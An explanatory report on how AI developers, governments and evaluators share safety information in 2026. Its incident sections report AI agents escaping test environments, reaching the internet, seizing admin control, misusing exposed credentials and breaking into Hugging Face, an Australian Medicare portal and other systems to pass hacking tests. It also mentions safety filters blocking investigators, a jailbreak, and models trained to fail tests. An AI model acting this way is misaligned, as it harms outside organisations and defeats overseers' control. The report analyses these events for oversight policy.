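The best-known information exchange through the Forum concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when an outsider breaches a model's terms of service by sending it huge numbers of questions and using the answers to build a competitor.

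*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models, identify those responsible and block them. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its model Claude.

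Sharing information can help AI developers detect copying that each would miss alone. Suppose that three companies each investigate any group of linked accounts that asks more than 100,000 questions a day. Someone copying the companies' models could send 90,000 questions a day to each and collect 270,000 answers without triggering an investigation. If the companies compare payment details or the wording of the questions, they may see that all three groups of accounts belong to the same customer.

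Firms also have an unusually strong motive to share this kind of information. In the sharing game described earlier, a firm that told a rival about an attacker lost 2 and the rival gained 5, so each firm did better by keeping quiet. But a copied model competes with every developer, so a firm also benefits when its warning leads a rival to shut a copier out. Suppose this benefit is worth 3. If the other firm shares, a firm gets 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 by sharing and 5 by keeping quiet. If the other firm keeps quiet, a firm gets 3 − 2 = 1 by sharing and 0 by keeping quiet. Sharing is better either way, even between firms that will never deal with each other again.

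Unauthorised distillation threatens developers' profits as well as security. According to Hindustan Times, US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, though this figure comes from one anonymous person. The companies had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on copying. Meserole told Congress that a copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anybody can misuse it once its maker releases it openly. The companies had both commercial and safety reasons to act, so we can't tell from this case which moved them.

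A warning that was bad for the developer's own business would be more revealing. Suppose a company finds, a month before a launch, that its new model can help design a dangerous virus. Telling its rivals would let them check their own models, but would also reveal what the new model can do and perhaps when it will launch. The agreement covers such a warning under capabilities of concern, but the Forum's progress update does not include one among the items it singles out as already shared (vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks).

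That is weak evidence that such warnings are rare, because companies choose which exchanges to talk about. OpenAI was lobbying Congress about Chinese copying when it confirmed its part in the effort, and it would have had less reason to publicise a warning about a dangerous flaw in its own product. Judging by the public record, firms seem to share most readily when their commercial interests coincide, but that record consists of one well-described case.

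Even in that case, the companies shared less than they might have. People familiar with the effort said uncertainty about antitrust law limited it. The worry is understandable, since antitrust authorities are wary of rivals who discuss how to keep out lower-priced competitors, as the three companies were doing. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for information about distillation.

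### A reporting system borrowed from aviation

Companies that build on other developers' models also need to know when those models go wrong, but they have no access to the Forum's channel. On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 technology organisations, proposed a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The proposal followed incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. One of the victims, the AI company Hugging Face, helped write the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat.

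The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes an exchange modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI. The exchange would notify anybody affected, look for recurring failures, and publish advice and tests for others to use. Reviews would cover the model and everything around it, including the tools it could use and the people supervising it. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single company controls the findings. The same procedures would apply to open and proprietary systems.

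It also includes deadlines, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. A member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security, legal and investigative limits. If a member discovered an exposure on a Thursday evening, its customers should hear by Sunday evening and the exchange by the following Wednesday.

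Near misses may be the most useful information for AI developers to share. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), points out that existing systems for disclosing software flaws suit AI agents badly. When an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no signature for others to search for. An agent that tests a boundary and fails does no harm, so its owner has no reason to tell anyone, although other companies running similar agents would want to know.

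Two of the aviation system's main attractions, waived penalties and anonymity, will be difficult to copy. The aviation regulator agreed to waive penalties for pilots, but SAFE would leave members' existing legal duties in place, and a private exchange has no power to waive a fine. Aviation reports also come from so many people that removing a name usually hides the reporter. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a detailed account of how a model escaped a test might identify its developer even with the name removed.

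The larger problem is that, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do not belong to the alliance, although Microsoft and Mistral do. Unless those four join the exchange separately, it will depend on customers and victims to report what these companies' models do. A victim can describe the break-in, but usually only the developer has records of what the agent was trying to achieve.

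Nvidia started the alliance in July and at first largely directed it, which gave competitors a reason to stay away. By September 2, Nvidia had moved the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation for open-source software. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, thought this would make it easier for other companies to contribute. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September.

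In October a questioner at a conference in Prague asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether members would really share information with their rivals. Weatherford pointed to the number of companies already taking part, but conceded that some would always ask whether sharing was best for them. A company can join an alliance without reporting any incidents, so the number of members doesn't show whether they will share information.

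### The AI-ISAC

The US government plans to create a clearinghouse like those that banks and other industries already have. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. It would spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which includes water utilities.

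Small utilities may need threat information most. Meserole told Congress that AI would probably make it worthwhile to attack poorly defended operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled hackers had previously thought not worth the effort. These organisations are outside the Forum, and his testimony does not describe how a warning from a Forum member would reach them.

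Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish. The government moved much faster on GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software flaws, which Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, and whose launch the White House announced on July 14. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes it as a voluntary scheme in which companies and agencies use advanced AI to find flaws and coordinate repairs. This helps a utility whose software has a known fault, but the scheme is not designed to pass on a warning that an AI developer's customer has been studying the utility's pumps.

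CISA's role in AI policy then became less certain. In November the White House was promoting a new AI task force that did not include the agency. Experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

Some people in the industry doubt that a new centre is necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by the information technology industry's clearinghouse, IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing clearinghouses. Meserole told Congress that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than building new institutions. A new centre might compete with both IT-ISAC and the organisation Meserole leads. They have a point, though, because a utility is more likely to open a message from a group it already belongs to. But a clearinghouse for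 water companies may have no staff who can judge whether a report about an AI model is serious. An AI-ISAC that assessed such reports and sent them on through the existing groups would solve this problem, but it would add a step at which a warning could stop.

Experts who study AI security consider better information sharing important, but not the most cost-effective improvement. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, and refined the results at a workshop. Building trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, while plans for responding to incidents ranked third.

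The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group and does not measure the effects of sharing. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations. They name testing, auditing and security standards among these, but not information sharing, so this result gives less cause for suspicion.

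## What do AI developers tell governments and outside evaluators before harm occurs?

An AI developer that hears a rival's model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into power grids, can check its own models for it. But it can't tell power companies which software to update first, and it rarely knows whether a foreign army is looking for such a tool. Governments are better placed to advise power companies and to find out what foreign armies are looking for, so developers send them warnings, test results and sometimes the models themselves. A few laws now require certain reports, but developers mostly choose what else to send.

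| Channel | Who sends | Who receives | What it covers | Is it binding? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before and after release | Developers sign voluntarily | Test the model and advise the developer |
| US pre-release framework | Developers of models with advanced hacking abilities | National Security Agency and other agencies | Early access, for up to 30 days | No | Classify the model and help choose its first users |
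| UK testing | Developers that agree to it | AI Security Institute | Models, often before release | No | Test the model and advise the developer |
| Private evaluation | Developers that invite it | METR and similar groups | Whatever access the developer grants | Only by contract | Publish what the contract allows |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | The developer | Governments | Models that cross the company's own danger thresholds | Mostly not | Depends on the government's other powers |
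| GOLD EAGLE | Anybody who finds a software flaw | US agencies and a university institute | Flaws in software, especially those found with AI | No | Check, rank and pass on reports, but not order repairs |

### Letting a government run the model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for abilities that affect national security. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the government can now examine models that Forum members hear nothing about through the Forum. Amazon and Meta are Forum members but were not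 among the five companies with CAISI agreements.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If an ordinary version refuses to write malware, testers learn only that the safeguards stopped that request. With the safeguards off, they can measure what a criminal could get from the model by bypassing them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testers to work on classified systems.

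By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST does not mention how many uncovered a serious danger or led a developer to change its plans, so the total doesn't show what the testing achieved. NIST describes the improvements that companies make afterwards as voluntary and mentions no power to stop a release. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, points out in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that CAISI also has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests.

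Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and also has no legal right of access. In late 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor published joint results from pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A second government's tests may catch a danger that the first government's missed, but this is less likely if both use the same methods.

### A review with secret rules

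President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a separate three-part process for bringing models that are good at hacking to the US government (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of hacking ability and decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
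3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The tests concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody design a virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

A May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days of early access, but some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing of that draft because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Under the version he signed, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

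Officials had finished the detailed framework by early August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported, but they did not publish it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive".

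A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and escape the label, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) accepts this in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* but argues for publishing the thresholds. For decades, export rules for encryption stated publicly how long a key could be before the rules applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A company could therefore work out its obligations without learning any secrets.

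Secrecy about which developers took part is harder to defend. Nobody can punish a developer for skipping a voluntary review, so the main pressure to take part is embarrassment. Customers can't apply that pressure if they don't know which developers skipped the review.

### Evaluators who need permission to publish

Developers also invite private groups to test their models. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement before the model's release in August 2025. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

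This condition is understandable, because without it OpenAI would probably have shared less, and METR's conclusions would have rested on weaker evidence. But METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it examined, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have done with an alarming draft.

If an evaluator needs developers' approval to publish its reports, what it publishes can mislead readers even if it is all true. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models and finds serious problems in 20. The developers approve all 80 reassuring reports but only 10 of the 20 alarming ones. Readers then see 90 reports, of which 11% are alarming, although the evaluator found serious problems in 20% of the models. If the evaluator could publish a list of every model it had tested, readers would know that ten reports were missing, and government officials could ask the developers of those models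 what had happened.

A confidentiality agreement may also prevent an evaluator from warning a government directly. Unless the agreement has an exception for serious dangers, the evaluator has to persuade the developer to pass the warning on.

### Promises to tell somebody

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy for how the company will look for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Some of these frameworks include a promise to inform governments. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says the company will "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its danger thresholds and poses a serious risk that the company has not brought under control. It then lists what that information "may" include. Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its October 2024 policy, promising to notify a US government body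 whenever a model needed more than the company's standard protections.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are partly due to companies not adopting practices their peers already use. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Companies had also weakened some promises in later versions without a clear explanation.

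Stelling and colleagues grant that vague wording may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. But a company that promises only to consider telling the government can keep that promise without telling it anything. California's law may even encourage vagueness, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

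The scores measure written policies, and companies may behave better or worse than their policies suggest. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models gives a better idea of what a developer tells a government in practice.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity. The model could find software flaws that people had overlooked for years, which would help both those trying to repair them and those trying to break in. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before similar tools became widely available. The company also briefed senior US officials on what the model could do.

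Developers rarely give such warnings in public, and this one reached people with the power to act. Gold credits Mythos with helping prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models, and Trump signed his order about two months after the announcement. The warning partly served Anthropic's interests, since calling a product too capable to release also advertises it. But keeping the model from most customers cost the company sales, at least for a time.

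By June Anthropic had Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to take both offline. De Mooy says officials used an export control order, which normally restricts what companies may supply to foreigners. The executive order had disclaimed compulsory licensing ten days earlier, but that disclaimer applied to only one section and did not limit the government's other powers.

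The government cited security concerns, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, one that defeated the safeguards for only some requests. Both accounts could be true, because the danger of a narrow jailbreak depends on which requests it works for. It is still dangerous if it provides help with attacking a hospital's network, but it hardly matters if the answers are already in textbooks. Outsiders would need to see the jailbreak to judge the danger, but publishing a working one would help attackers.

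Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. The shutdown lasted 19 days, counting both the first and last. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames the episode on the lack of standard processes, unclear law and obstacles to sharing information. Without a common set of facts, she writes, both sides improvised the rules. She thinks the government's behaviour looked punitive and arbitrary and left little trust between officials and companies.

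### Does candour invite restriction?

The events of June are weak evidence that briefing officials is a mistake, though other developers could easily draw that conclusion. According to Anthropic, a jailbreak led to the shutdown, and the government might have acted on one even if the company had briefed nobody in the spring. Still, developers have to guess how officials will react to a disclosure, and that uncertainty makes silence more attractive.

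Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer discovers a dangerous capability shortly before a launch. If it tells the government, there is a 30% chance of a restriction that costs the company $100 million, an average cost of $30 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that officials find out anyway and angrily impose a restriction that costs $200 million. Keeping quiet is therefore cheaper, at $20 million on average.

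Government testing can reverse this. If tests raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 20%, silence costs $40 million and the developer does better by disclosing the problem first. The government could also promise to restrict companies less often when they volunteer a warning. If this cut the chance of a restriction from 30% to 15%, a warning would cost the developer only $15 million. The promise works only if companies believe it, and they have probably been harder to convince since June. Testing doesn't require the same trust, but under the present agreements a developer that wants to hide something can decline to hand over the model.

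The calculation leaves out what the company's staff think about causing a disaster, and it treats all restrictions as losses, though some would be justified. If a model really could cripple a hospital network, a 19-day shutdown while engineers fixed the safeguards would be a good outcome, and officials should not promise never to impose one. They could instead promise to state what evidence would lead to a restriction and what the company would have to do to end it.

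De Mooy suspects that developers have cooperated because resisting would be worse for them. She points out that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks the same summer. OpenAI may have been sensibly cautious, or reacting to what had happened to Anthropic, or both.

### GOLD EAGLE

Models like Mythos can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. The same executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for such findings, and the White House announced it twelve days late. It belongs to the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but the administration did not specify at the launch who would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

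Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in the control software for a make of water pump. Her report should travel as follows.

1. She submits it through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates.
2. Software checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it, and AI helps to rank it by urgency.
3. If the report meets CISA's standards, it opens a case, and specialists can take it to the company that makes the software.
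4. That company writes a patch. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the software maker and the researcher all go public at the same time, so that users get clear information promptly.
5. The water utility installs the patch.

The utility that owns the pumps is therefore the last to learn about a flaw. When GOLD EAGLE opened, its administrators were still building a way to tell those affected about flaws without leaking the information. A patch may not solve the problem, because some industrial equipment is custom-made and hard to update. The utility then needs advice on other ways to protect the pumps.

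Specialists disagreed in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on the disclosure of software flaws, thought a hub could do real good if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everybody affected. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, saw less need for the checking, because organisations using models like Mythos have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. He thought the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can help a small utility decide which of 50 patches to install first.

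Moussouris doubted that the specialists at Carnegie Mellon had enough analysts, and thought that reports could wait for weeks or months. If 500 reports came in each week and analysts could handle 400, the queue would grow by 100 a week. After 20 weeks it would hold 2,000 reports, and a new one would wait five weeks. Ranking shortens the wait for urgent reports but lengthens it for the rest, and it depends on the software correctly identifying which ones are urgent. Attackers can use AI to exploit a newly discovered flaw within minutes.

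A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target, because hackers could find in one place what they now have to steal from many software companies separately. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that intruders have already got into some systems at a Treasury bureau that handles financial crime data. The report does not connect the break-in with GOLD EAGLE, but the break-in makes it harder for the Treasury to persuade software companies that their secrets are safe.

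Trust matters because participation is voluntary. GOLD EAGLE relies on the executive order and on the legal protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, but they may not reassure everyone. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. A law firm's guide, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), recommends that companies also check the terms of participation, since a contract could protect them if the Act expired or did not cover their activities.

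Alex Stamos, another security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government did not need to step in. IBM, the Linux Foundation and Lorenc's own company have each started projects to coordinate repairs. Stamos would rather restore the staff and partnerships that CISA has lost, because Congress had already given that agency the job. His argument is strongest on relationships, since software companies have dealt with CISA and Carnegie Mellon for years, while the Treasury's relationships are mainly with banks.

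GOLD EAGLE's results so far are unclear. The White House (2026) said at the launch that it had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive still could not tell how much value it would create. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody will know whether GOLD EAGLE helped. The most useful figure would be the time from a report to an installed patch, compared with the time for similar flaws reported directly to the software maker. A count of reports received would mostly measure how active the AI models had been.

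### Warning about an ability instead of a flaw

GOLD EAGLE handles flaws in particular pieces of software, which the software's maker can usually repair. A model's dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a poison, can't be patched in the same way. The model's developer can add safeguards, but hospitals, police forces and chemical suppliers may also need to prepare, especially if another company's model will soon have the same ability and fewer safeguards.

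*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a clearinghouse for reports of dual-use AI capabilities, meaning those that can serve both good and harmful ends. Developers and others who found evidence of such a capability would send it to a coordinator, either voluntarily or because a law required it. The coordinator would pick out the serious reports and pass them to people who could analyse the danger or defend against it. The main benefit would be more time to prepare defences. For example, if protecting hospitals takes six months and criminals will get a comparable model in nine, the warning has to arrive within the first three months.

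Project Glasswing did part of this without a coordinator, but Anthropic had to choose the recipients. A company knows its own customers and the best-known companies in each industry, but may never have heard of a small-town water utility. The executive order directed CISA to help utilities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it did not create a general duty to warn them when a developer finds a new danger.

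Developers also need information from governments, but secrecy rules often prevent governments from sharing it. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group can make every ingredient of a chemical weapon except one. An AI company's filters allow questions about that ingredient because it has ordinary industrial uses. The agency can't tell the company which questions to watch for without revealing what it knows, so the company can't test its model against this threat.

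Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center. Government and company staff with security clearances would work there on classified systems. Companies would learn enough about real threats to design tests and filters, and would report suspicious users in return. She would give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where companies and officials have no established way to exchange warnings. Frequent cyberattacks have led defenders to build channels and gain experience, but biological attacks are rare.

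She considers the need urgent because models are improving quickly in biology. In 2025, one outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field, though she acknowledges that the test measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. A fusion centre could help to assess that ability, because people who know where real weapons programmes got stuck could judge whether a model's answers would have helped.

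Existing bodies can do some of this work. CAISI can already test models on classified systems, and the Frontier Model Forum connects several of the main developers. Hersman argues that both lack the legal authority, the secure equipment and enough cleared staff to exchange intelligence routinely. Giving CAISI these might be quicker than founding a new centre, though scientists who test models may be reluctant to pass on reports about users.

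Earlier American fusion centres had discouraging results. After September 11, states and cities set up dozens of them to combine information about terrorism. In 2012 a Senate investigation found that the reports they sent to Washington were often poor, late and of little use against terrorists. Some reports also endangered civil liberties. Those centres received tips about the general public from many local police forces, whereas the one Hersman proposes would deal with a handful of companies and a few kinds of weapon. But the companies have hundreds of millions of users between them, so she is right to include strong protection for civil liberties.

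A fusion centre might have given Anthropic and the government the same evidence about the jailbreak in June. They could still have disagreed about whether the risk justified a shutdown, even if they agreed on how the jailbreak worked. The centre could also have made companies more nervous, because the officials receiving their confidential reports would work for the same government that had just taken two models offline. By contrast, NASA's aviation reporting system won pilots' trust partly because NASA had no power over them. Before sharing anything, developers would want to know whether the centre could pass it to the officials who issue export control orders.

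## Who was told, and when, after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had to give warnings about their own models, which had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were running as agents, meaning they could use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. The break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, and nobody at either company had ordered them. Only the developers had full records of what their agents had done, so most victims depended on the company responsible to tell them.

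The table below has separate columns for telling the victim and telling the public, because the two can happen weeks apart and serve different purposes. The victim needs to fix the vulnerability, while other developers need to know what to look for in their own records.

| Event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told the affected party | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
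| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) |
| OpenAI's agents in accounts on four other services, July | Unknown | By July 28 | Unknown | July 28 |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic | July 24 | July 27, though it had still not reached one of them by July 30 | July 30 |
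| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | OpenAI | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| OpenAI's agents posting on a German wiki, date unknown | Unknown | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters | Unknown | September 4 |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and data. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected them itself. It cut them off on July 13, according to Dubach's online summary of the company's later report. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had attacked it, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model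 was responsible.

The company's staff had used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work. The staff then switched to an open model on their own machines. The analysis still could not identify the attacker, because a victim can see what an agent does on its servers but usually not which company is running it.

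The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, its security staff traced a July 19 alert about odd activity in its research systems to a hacking test, which they began shutting down. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

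Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company therefore had a clue that was much more useful when combined with the other's. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on July 17, a longer conversation that day might have revealed the connection three days earlier.

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21, very soon after learning of it, but had lost much more time before then. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an internal system that supplied software, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control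 of the same internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the July 5 problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Knowledge was similarly divided within General Motors in the ignition switch case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The distinction matters because better detection would not have helped on June 27, when staff had the alert and had correctly traced it to the test.

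OpenAI gave one prompt warning, telling the maker of the internal system about a flaw on July 6, a day after finding the damage. Computer security has long-standing customs for reporting a flaw to the company that can repair it, but none for warning outsiders that one's own software may reach their systems. OpenAI's investigators later found that an agent had used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential as early as May 13. Agents used more of these credentials on May 26, though OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected with the July attack. If somebody had noticed the first case and told Hugging Face, the company would have had about eight weeks to look for other exposed credentials.

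The agents also used accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI (2026) promised on July 28 to keep notifying the owners of such services directly. It did not say whether the account holders, who are not always the owners, would also be notified.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement also served as a warning to its rivals. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests afterwards. Anthropic says it started the review on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the security testing company where the incidents had begun in a test environment. It told the public on July 30.

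According to PBS, the earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. Once somebody looked, finding it took two days. NIST's advice to search stored logs that nobody regularly reviews applies to AI developers too.

Spot checks would probably not have been enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) puts the number of test runs that Anthropic reviewed at 141,006, and Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among them, or one in 23,501. If Anthropic had picked 1,000 runs at random, its chance of including even one of the six would have been

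1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

Two of the three organisations said they had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. Anthropic told the first two within three days, including a weekend, although it could probably have kept quiet, at least for a while. This is better evidence of willingness to disclose than OpenAI's same-day notice to Hugging Face, because OpenAI made its discovery while talking to Hugging Face, which already had the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

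The sequence is also a reason to publish incidents as well as notify victims. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, Anthropic would have had less reason to search. A message through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel might also have prompted Anthropic to search, but it would not have reached developers outside the Forum.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed what it described as billions of test and training runs. By August 12 its security team had recorded that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

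OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10. Most reports date the break-in to June 18, 84 days earlier. It was already June 19 in Australia, so the gap was 83 days by Australian dates.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the e-mail's path using documents released to the Australian Parliament on November 23 at a senator's request. The e-mail arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, when they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers heard seven days after the e-mail arrived, and the prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety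 Institute heard two days later.

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took five to read the e-mail, check it and act. The reporting delay is harder to excuse than the detection delay because OpenAI already knew that its agent had done something wrong. During those 29 days, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

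Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the response "not good enough" and had concluded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in by itself.

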